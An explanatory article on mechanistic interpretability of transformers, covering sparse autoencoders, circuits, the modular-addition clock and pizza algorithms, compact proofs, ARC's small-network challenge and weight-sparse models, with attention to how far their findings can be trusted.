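# Mechanistic interpretability of large transformer models and how far its findings can be trusted

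## What a mechanistic interpretation claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. Today it mostly studies transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. Developers choose a transformer's architecture and training procedure. Training then sets the billions of numbers (the parameters, or weights) that determine what the model does, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. An interpretation is a human-readable statement of what some part of a model represents or computes, such as "this part tracks whether the text is in French" or "these two parts copy a name from earlier in the text".

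Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can observe every number inside a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter the network wherever they like. But researchers lack a short explanation of what those numbers do together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such an explanation mechanistic only if it meets four requirements. It must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the product around it, with its sampling rules, tools and written-out reasoning. It must be ontic, meaning that the things it mentions really exist in the network and are not convenient fictions. It must be causal-mechanistic, going step by step from input to output without gaps. And it must be falsifiable, so that some experiment could show it to be wrong. Researchers usually use the term more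 loosely. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, ask only that a study work on the model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. Much of the literature explains a few of the steps from input to output at best.

The ideas behind mechanistic interpretability predate its name. In the 1980s researchers studied how a network spreads one concept over many units, and in 2014 Zeiler and Fergus showed that the early layers of an image classifier respond to edges and the later ones to more complex patterns. The modern programme dates from 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues described image networks as circuits built from understandable features. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to language models. Later studies examined particular behaviours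 in small models, such as continuing repeated text and choosing the right name in a sentence about giving. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and by mid-2024 other groups were extracting them from models with billions of parameters.

### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

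At each token position the model maintains a long list of numbers, the residual stream. The list starts out as a code for the token itself. Every layer of the transformer reads from it and adds to it, in two stages:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The first stage consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head adds at the current position. The second stage, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward part), treats each position separately:

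$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ turns the residual stream into a longer list of hidden units, called neurons. The function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately (in the original transformer it replaces negative values with zero), and $W_2$ converts the result into a vector that is added to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into logits. An activation is any number or list of numbers that the model computes along the way, in a neuron, a head or the stream.

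Since the layers only add to the residual stream, its final value is the starting code plus everything the heads and MLPs contributed. A researcher can therefore calculate how much one head added to the logit for "Paris". Transformers also rescale the stream between stages, but for a given input one can treat this as roughly a fixed multiplication. A more serious limitation is that the sum shows only direct contributions. What a head adds in layer 5 also changes what layer 6 computes, and measuring that indirect effect requires changing the head's output and rerunning the model.

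### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a unit of meaning that researchers attribute to the model. It is usually a direction in the model's activations, meaning a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present more or less strongly. For example, one feature might be stronger wherever the text mentions the colour blue.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, which makes them polysemantic. It would be more convenient, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) remarks, if every neuron stood for one feature, such as a red patch or a left-facing curve. According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Similarly, ten piano keys used to summon people in a large house give ten signals if each person has one key, but 120 if each person has a chord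 of three keys. Listeners can tell the chords apart as long as few sound at once, but when several do, they may hear one that nobody played. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

Researchers who accept the hypothesis look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. A transcoder is similar but imitates an MLP layer. Researchers can build a replacement model by substituting transcoders for some of the layers in a copy of the model. They can then use it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. The part of the original activations that an SAE or transcoder fails to reproduce is its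 reconstruction error.

A circuit is a set of model parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour. For example, if each word is one token, a model given the text "Mrs Okafor opened the letter. Then Mrs" can use two attention heads to predict "Okafor". The head in the earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "Okafor" contains the information "preceded by Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the later head's query matches that record, and the head copies "Okafor" forward. Barez and colleagues report that this pair, the induction circuit, is sufficient for the behaviour in a two-layer model without MLPs. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

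### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations, for instance whether a restaurant review is favourable. It finds correlations, so a successful probe doesn't show that changing those activations would change the model's output.

The remaining tools change something inside the model to see how its output changes. Ablation switches a part off or sets it to a neutral value, such as its average. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of two prompts, "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If copying an activation from the Italy run into the France run moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.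 Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. Adding a direction for politeness, for example, should make the replies more courteous.

### Four kinds of claim

Researchers can use the same experiment to support very different claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the differences with a model's refusal of harmful requests, and this section uses the same example.

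The most modest claim is that a representation is present. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse prompts outside the probe's training set, then refusal is decodable at that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal or that anything downstream depends on the information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the word "representation" for activations that meet three conditions, adapted from earlier work by Harding. A successful probe meets only the first, which is that the activations carry information about the property. The model must also perform worse without that information, and patching the information into an unrelated run must make the model treat that run's input as if it had the property.

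A stronger claim is that the representation causes a behaviour. Supporting it requires an intervention and a comparison with a similar intervention that should have no effect. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much the comparison matters. The experiment placed a hint before multiple-choice questions, a sentence saying that an expert had concluded in favour of a particular wrong option. This hint raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. The experiment then tested whether the model's later explanation of its answer drew on its internal record of the hint. In the most promising case, a direction in the activations recovered the hint's content with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and intervening on it had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random direction of matched geometry. Many papers would have reported only that comparison. But a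 direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels, which could carry no information about the hint, reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect.

Even a clean causal result shows only that changing this part changes refusal under the conditions tested. Changing other parts may have the same effect, and the effect may disappear on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the model's refusals). Joshi and colleagues therefore advise against calling such a part *the* refusal mechanism.

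Saying that a set of parts implements a named algorithm is a stronger claim still. Researchers ablate the circuit to see whether the behaviour fails, then run the circuit with everything outside it held at reference values to see whether the behaviour survives. Neither test establishes which algorithm the circuit uses, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. For example, adding two numbers by carrying digits gives the same answer as looking up the sum in a table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to a model, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the model's own. Researchers can test this by intervening on the intermediate steps,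 for example by swapping one intermediate value between two inputs and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Such tests matter because a model may not use the algorithm a person would. A small transformer trained on modular addition, for instance, used Fourier transforms instead of carrying digits.

All of these are presence claims: they say that a model contains some representation or mechanism. An absence claim says that it does not contain one, for instance that no hidden trigger would switch off refusal. One well-tested case can establish presence. An absence claim covers every part of the model and every input it might receive, so it needs either a complete inventory of the relevant parts or good evidence that the search would have found the thing if it were there. Merely failing to find it is much weaker evidence. Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a failed test supports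 only the verdict "not established", because the information may sit in another subspace, in a nonlinear code or in components that nobody tested. Barez and colleagues list verifying absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They also say that mechanistic explanations often capture one causal pathway and miss the others, which undermines an absence claim but not a presence claim.

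Papers do not always distinguish these claims clearly. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", so it measures loose language rather than false findings. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten well-known papers. In eight of them, a good validation score wholly or partly replaced a statement of the assumptions under which that score would single out the proposed mechanism. The sample was hand-picked and had a single coder. A follow-up with two coders found no section on assumptions in any of 30 papers, but this adds little because the coders worked from titles and abstracts, where such a section would not be expected.

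### What "approximate" means

Explanatory faithfulness is a matter of degree, and an explanation can fall short in more than one way. Its predicted activations may be close to the real ones without matching them. It may account for only part of the behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour it describes. An explanation may also hold for the inputs researchers tried but fail on others.

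There is no measurement noise, so the unexplained 20 to 40 percent is computation that the explanation leaves out, such as redundant pathways and the handling of unusual cases. Someone who wants to adjust a chatbot's tone can probably accept that gap, but someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour has no reason to assume that it lies in the explained part. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also say which metric defines precision. A claim to have explained 80 percent of a behaviour means little unless the reader knows the metric and the inputs.

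### Where error enters

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. They complain that researchers have often treated descriptions as if they had been checked, presenting hypotheses as conclusions. An explanation can go wrong at five points in this sequence.

A mechanistic interpretation can start from the wrong units. The architecture supplies neurons, heads and layers, but neurons and heads can both be polysemantic, and some representations seem to span several layers. Using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead avoids these problems but assumes that the model's concepts are directions in activation space and that only a few are active at a time.

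Using learned features introduces reconstruction error. In one test on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, replacing real activations with SAE reconstructions cut performance by 10 percent when the SAEs were trained on data from the task, and by 40 percent when they were trained on the full range of text. Any feature the SAE missed cannot appear in later diagrams.

An attribution graph for a single prompt can have too many nodes and connections for anyone to read, so researchers prune the weak ones and merge others into groups. But many weak influences can add up to a strong one, and a connection that hardly matters on one prompt may matter a good deal on another.

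Labelling introduces another kind of error, because a feature can be measured correctly and still be described wrongly. The usual method is to look at the texts on which a feature is most active and name what they have in common. When Bolukbasi and colleagues tried this on BERT, an older language model, annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions depending on which dataset the example texts came from. Sharkey and colleagues add that the method often yields plausible labels even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

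Finally, an interpretation depends on the choice of test inputs. Patching activations between the prompts about Italy and France can reveal the parts of the model that distinguish the two countries, but not the parts that make the answer a city, because both prompts ask for a city and swapping those activations changes nothing. A circuit built from such pairs will omit those parts, and testing it on more pairs of the same kind will not reveal the omission.

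## Full explanations of small models

When a network is small enough, researchers can test it on every possible input. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* with a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, each with one right answer. Their explanation of this network is among the most complete in the field.

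### Adding modulo 113

The network reads three tokens (the numbers $a$ and $b$ and an equals sign) and predicts the answer at the equals sign. It has four attention heads, 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers, with roughly 227,000 parameters in total. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 percent of the questions. It soon memorised those but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 percent, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

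The network treats numbers as positions on a circle. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, the number $n$ sits at the angle $w_k n$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Going up by 113 always brings the point back to where it started, so adding angles takes care of the remainder automatically. But the network's starting code for each number contains only the cosine and sine of the angle, not the angle itself. Getting from these to the cosine and sine of the sum takes two identities from school trigonometry. If $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$ are the angles of the two inputs, the identities are:

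$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

The attention heads and the MLP carry out these multiplications. The output weights then compare the result with every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of such cosines over five frequencies:

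$$\mathrm{logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

If $a = 100$ and $b = 50$, the sum is 150 and the answer is 150 − 113 = 37. For $c = 37$, $a+b-c$ equals 113, so every cosine completes a whole number of cycles and equals 1. For $c = 38$, $a+b-c$ equals 112. With the single frequency $k = 1$, the score of 38 would be $\cos(2\pi \cdot 112/113) = 0.9985$, only 0.0015 below the score of 37, so a slight error anywhere in the network could reverse their order.

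A higher frequency only moves the problem. With $k = 14$ the score of 38 drops to 0.71, but 45 now scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of a full turn. Every frequency has near misses like this, but they fall on different numbers, so adding the cosines together separates the right answer from all the others. If the five frequencies have equal weight, the scores are as follows (each figure is rounded separately):

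| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong candidate scores higher than 53, which ties with 21.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the model's weights as well as its outputs. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, reproduce the matrix that maps neurons to logits with an error of less than 0.55 percent of the matrix's size. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounts for more than 85 percent of the variation in activation. The sum of five cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the logits.

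They then used ablation. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) by 3 percent. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly harmed performance, while deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70 percent. The 3 and 70 percent changes don't matter in practice, because the original loss was only about 0.00000024. Ablating the ten directions was more informative. Keeping only these in the MLP's output halved the loss, while removing only these raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. The formula leaves 5 percent of the variation in the logits unexplained, but that remainder is noise for this task, since the network does slightly better without it.

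This account also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would have done at earlier points in training with the five frequencies alone. This score began to improve after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before the network showed any progress on the unseen questions. The network built the circular method gradually alongside its memorised answers. The apparent jump came later, when the training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

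### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that many small transformers do not add in this way. They called the method described above the "clock". They trained networks to add modulo 59, and in some of them they fixed the attention so that every position always received the same weight. The clock has to multiply the two inputs together, and it uses attention to do so. The networks with fixed attention still learned the task, and their codes for the numbers also formed circles.

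These networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding the angles. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and so do 12 and 4, and 6 and 10. The midpoint of each pair lies on the straight line through 2 and 8. Every possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or equivalently which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls into. This takes absolute values and no multiplication, and ordinary neurons can compute absolute values easily. The resulting logit has an extra factor:

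$$\mathrm{logit}_{\mathrm{pizza}}(c) = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other, like 5 and 11 on the clock face, because the midpoint is then the centre, which belongs to no slice. A pizza network got 32.8 percent of the questions right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three circles of different frequencies. Accuracy was higher with three because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another.

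Zhong and colleagues could tell the two methods apart because the logit for the right answer depends on $a-b$ in the pizza method but not in the clock method. For each circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the logits. The clock formula, though wrong for this network, still explained 75 percent, so a researcher who had tested only the clock formula could have reported a reasonable fit.

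As Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from fixed to normal, the networks switched sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched later. Some used both at once, and many used no recognisable form of either. Only 34 percent of one-layer networks that solved the task perfectly had circular codes by the researchers' strict criterion, and the figure was 6 to 12 percent for networks with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. These proportions come from a sweep over unusual attention settings, so they are weak evidence of how common the clock is in standard transformers. But they show that a correct explanation of one network may not apply to another that gives the same answers.

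In their account of the pizza algorithm, Zhong and colleagues established what the MLP does by listing its outputs for all possible inputs, but they did not explain how its neurons produce those outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) described the MLP as performing numerical integration, in which the neurons together approximate an integral by a sum. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) then proposed that clock, pizza and other variants are all versions of one more abstract algorithm. If so, whether two networks use "the same" algorithm depends on how detailed the description is.

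### Other operations

The numbers in modular addition form a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Other examples are the 118 rotations and reflections of a regular polygon with 59 sides, and the 120 ways of reordering five objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that small networks learn all such groups by a generalisation of the Fourier method, in which the network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the two input matrices, and gives the highest logit to the element whose matrix matches the product.

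The explanation accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the logits for addition modulo 113 and 118. It accounted for only 46 to 68 percent in three networks trained on the polygon task and 59 percent in one trained on reorderings of five objects, although all of these networks solved their tasks almost without error. Yet keeping only the part of the logits that the explanation describes lowered the reordering network's loss. An explanation can therefore pass an ablation test while leaving two fifths of the variation in the logits unexplained.

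Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on reorderings and concluded instead that the networks use cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the whole group. Wu and colleagues then proposed a third account, meant to reconcile the other two. The three teams disagreed about the algorithm even though each had every weight of a very small network and could run every input.

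A similar disagreement about networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime had a simpler cause. Earlier researchers had looked for a few key frequencies in these networks and found all frequencies in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that they had listed the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents: 2 is $3^2$, 6 is $3^3$, and their product, 5, is $3^5$. Once the numbers are in order of exponent, multiplication becomes addition, and the same analysis shows that the network is another clock.

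### Explanations as proofs

Disputes like these call for a measure of how good an explanation is that doesn't depend on the researcher's choice of test. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggested turning the explanation into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least a given figure. Anyone can prove the exact accuracy of a small network by running every input, but that proof is very long and requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof of nearly the same figure. The method therefore scores an explanation on the accuracy proved and the computation needed to check the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can score any step-by-step causal explanation, however it was found. Wu and colleagues used it for their account of groups.

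Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible sequences. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. Since the largest number gets most of the attention, it usually becomes the answer.

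A proof has to cover the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. It assumes those parts take the most harmful values possible, whereas ordinary ablation would set them to neutral values.

| Proof | What it relies on | Operations to check | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the network | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's division into separate paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
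| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends mainly on the size of each number | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, cruder bounds | The same, with a looser treatment of sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It only has to check certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, because if these particular transformers are right on those, they are also right on all the sequences that mix them. The shorter proofs do without even these checks and guarantee a much lower accuracy. Among shorter proofs of the same kind, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, so it does seem to track faithfulness.

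The researchers could not shorten the proofs further because small errors could accumulate. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each very close to a simple one. The differences look like random noise, and in the real network they largely fail to add up. But a proof cannot assume this, and if it allows for the worst way the errors could combine, the total is orders of magnitude larger than the true error and the proof guarantees almost nothing. The only remedy Gross and colleagues found was to multiply the matrices out in full, which makes the proof long again. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem would get worse with every layer. One alternative they mention is to give up worst-case guarantees and estimate how errors typically behave.

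### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the compact-proofs work, has taken up this idea with *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks and released in January 2026. ARC presents them as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand large models completely. It has concentrated on recurrent networks trained to give the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read the sequence one number at a time and update their neurons at each step.

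For ARC, explaining such a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without generalising from sample runs. One way to grade the estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. A stricter method, surprise accounting, adds up in bits every coincidence that the explanation includes without a reason, plus whatever remains surprising about the accuracy given the explanation. An explanation amounts to full understanding if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

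The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and compares two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. Its decision depends on the sign of $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, whose coefficients differ in each of six wedges of the input plane. In four wedges, the coefficients guarantee the right sign. In the other two, $a_0$ and $a_1$ are equal to within one part in 2,048, so the network errs only on a sliver of inputs. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits of surprise, comparing the coefficients in four wedges adds 4, and the two near-equalities add 22. ARC considers the total of 40 bits plausibly low enough to count as full understanding.

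A 32-parameter network that handles three numbers is already too deep for a wedge-by-wedge check to be an adequate explanation, but ARC thinks it has "more-or-less" understood this network using approximate symmetries. It has not explained the next network it worked on seriously, which has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, for example, and others track the largest number with a recent one left out. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons have too many connections to untangle in this way, and ARC could not derive the trained network's accuracy from what it knew. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to produce estimates as good as those from random sampling for this network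 and most of the larger ones in the collection.

The modular-addition transformer has about 500 times as many parameters as this network, so the number of parameters alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to explain. Modular addition has a regular structure that lets five frequencies account for nearly everything the network does, while finding the second-largest number apparently has no such structure. The standards for an explanation also differ, since Nanda and colleagues confirmed theirs by running the network on all its inputs, which ARC would not accept as a deduction from the weights.

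In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) writes that ARC hopes this work will let researchers record structure as it forms during a network's training and use that record to improve an estimator of the network's behaviour. The estimator would calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and training would then push that probability down. Finding a failure that happens once in a billion inputs takes around a billion samples, but an estimate based on the weights might not require observing any failures.

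So far ARC has such an estimator only for MLPs. Given an MLP's weights, it estimates the average output over random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. But this result holds on average over random weights, and training produces weights with structure that someone has to find first. Winer lists other things the programme still lacks, including a way to deal with real inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, and a precise definition of good behaviour. Even if the programme succeeded, it would produce a number rather than a human-readable account. ARC says that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for it.

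### Training a model to be easier to explain

Another option is to change the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, working at OpenAI, trained language models in which almost all the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. After every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. The models learned to write Python code.

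The researchers then made up 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary, dense model that predicts text equally well. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest intact badly damaged performance on its task.

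The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to omit the second bracket. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size, because it concerned inputs that had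 not been used to find the circuit.

These were favourable cases. The researchers picked three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. They thought it might be possible to find the quotation-mark circuit without knowing the task in advance, because its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model. They expected this to be difficult for the bracket circuit, where the components have about 1,500 connections.

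Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Increasing the size improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, which rules out building a leading model this way.

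They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", small learned maps that translate the activations of one model into those of the other at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These tests show that some signals correspond between the two models, but not that the dense model computes them with the same circuit.

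Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories and mostly found smaller circuits in the sparse models too. But the search for the smallest circuit can produce a mechanism that the model doesn't use. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 percent accuracy. For the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she", the circuit had about 10 nodes.

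In another test, the sentences mentioned two people of opposite sex, and the right pronoun was the one for the person named first. The search often returned a circuit that chose the opposite of the second person's sex. This works on those sentences but fails when both people are of the same sex, whereas the full model was right in 81 percent of such cases. Drori set the unused parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had used averages, and he concedes that averages might have given more faithful circuits. The criticism applies to the search procedure and doesn't settle whether sparse training is worthwhile.

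Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They removed a weight, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. By their strictest criterion, 15 percent of the non-zero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues had a reliable rule, as did 9.6 percent of those in a sparse model from Drori. The figures for two dense models were 1.5 and 0.4 percent. Sparse training helps, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no simple description. Even a reliable rule predicts only when a weight matters and doesn't fully explain what the weight does.

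Removing weights after training doesn't seem to bring the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined image transformers pruned this way. Their circuits contained fewer weights, but only because the whole model did, and each circuit used at least as large a share of the remaining weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead rewrites the weights of an existing dense model as products of sparse matrices.

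### What changes with size

Each small network had one task, and the researchers knew what it was. Nanda and colleagues could look for trigonometry because mathematicians already know how addition on a circle works, and Gross and colleagues knew the right answer for every sequence. Nobody can write down the correct continuation of every text, or list everything a large language model has learned to do. Researchers who study large models, such as Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, therefore pick one narrow behaviour to explain. The same part of the model may do something different on other inputs.

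Large models also have too many possible inputs to list. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because that was the longest length they could check by brute force, and each further number would have made the list 64 times longer. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Researchers can therefore test ablations on only a sample of prompts, and Drori's pronoun circuits show that a sample can be badly misleading when every sentence in it shares some accidental property. An exhaustive check would have exposed the problem with those circuits in a small network, but in a large one several explanations can fit the results of every test run so far.

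Finally, large models have many more parts. The errors that spoiled the shorter proofs came from multiplying a few matrices in a one-layer network, and large models have dozens of layers. The work so far has also relied on people inspecting individual neurons and connections, which takes about a day per circuit even in models designed to be readable. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for complex behaviour would be so large that other AI systems would have to interpret them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

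## Learned features as the units of explanation

Because neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic, researchers have looked for other units of explanation. Sharkey and colleagues connect the early focus on neurons to biology's "neuron doctrine", which treats the single neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. Biologists have since found polysemantic neurons in brains too. If superposition causes the polysemanticity in models, older methods such as principal component analysis cannot list all of a model's features, because they return at most one direction per dimension of the activations.

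Vision scientists had already worked on a similar problem in the 1990s. They rebuilt photographs from a large stock of patterns, using only a few for each photograph, and found that the patterns resembled those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. According to Barez and colleagues, such methods usually run a new search for the right combination for each input, which is too slow for a language model's activations. Interpretability researchers therefore train a second network to predict the combination in one step.

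### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$, with one number per feature. The decoder adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its number, to give an approximation $\hat h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Most papers use "feature" both for these learned directions and for the concepts that the model supposedly uses. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts.

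Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise the average of this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|d_i\|$$

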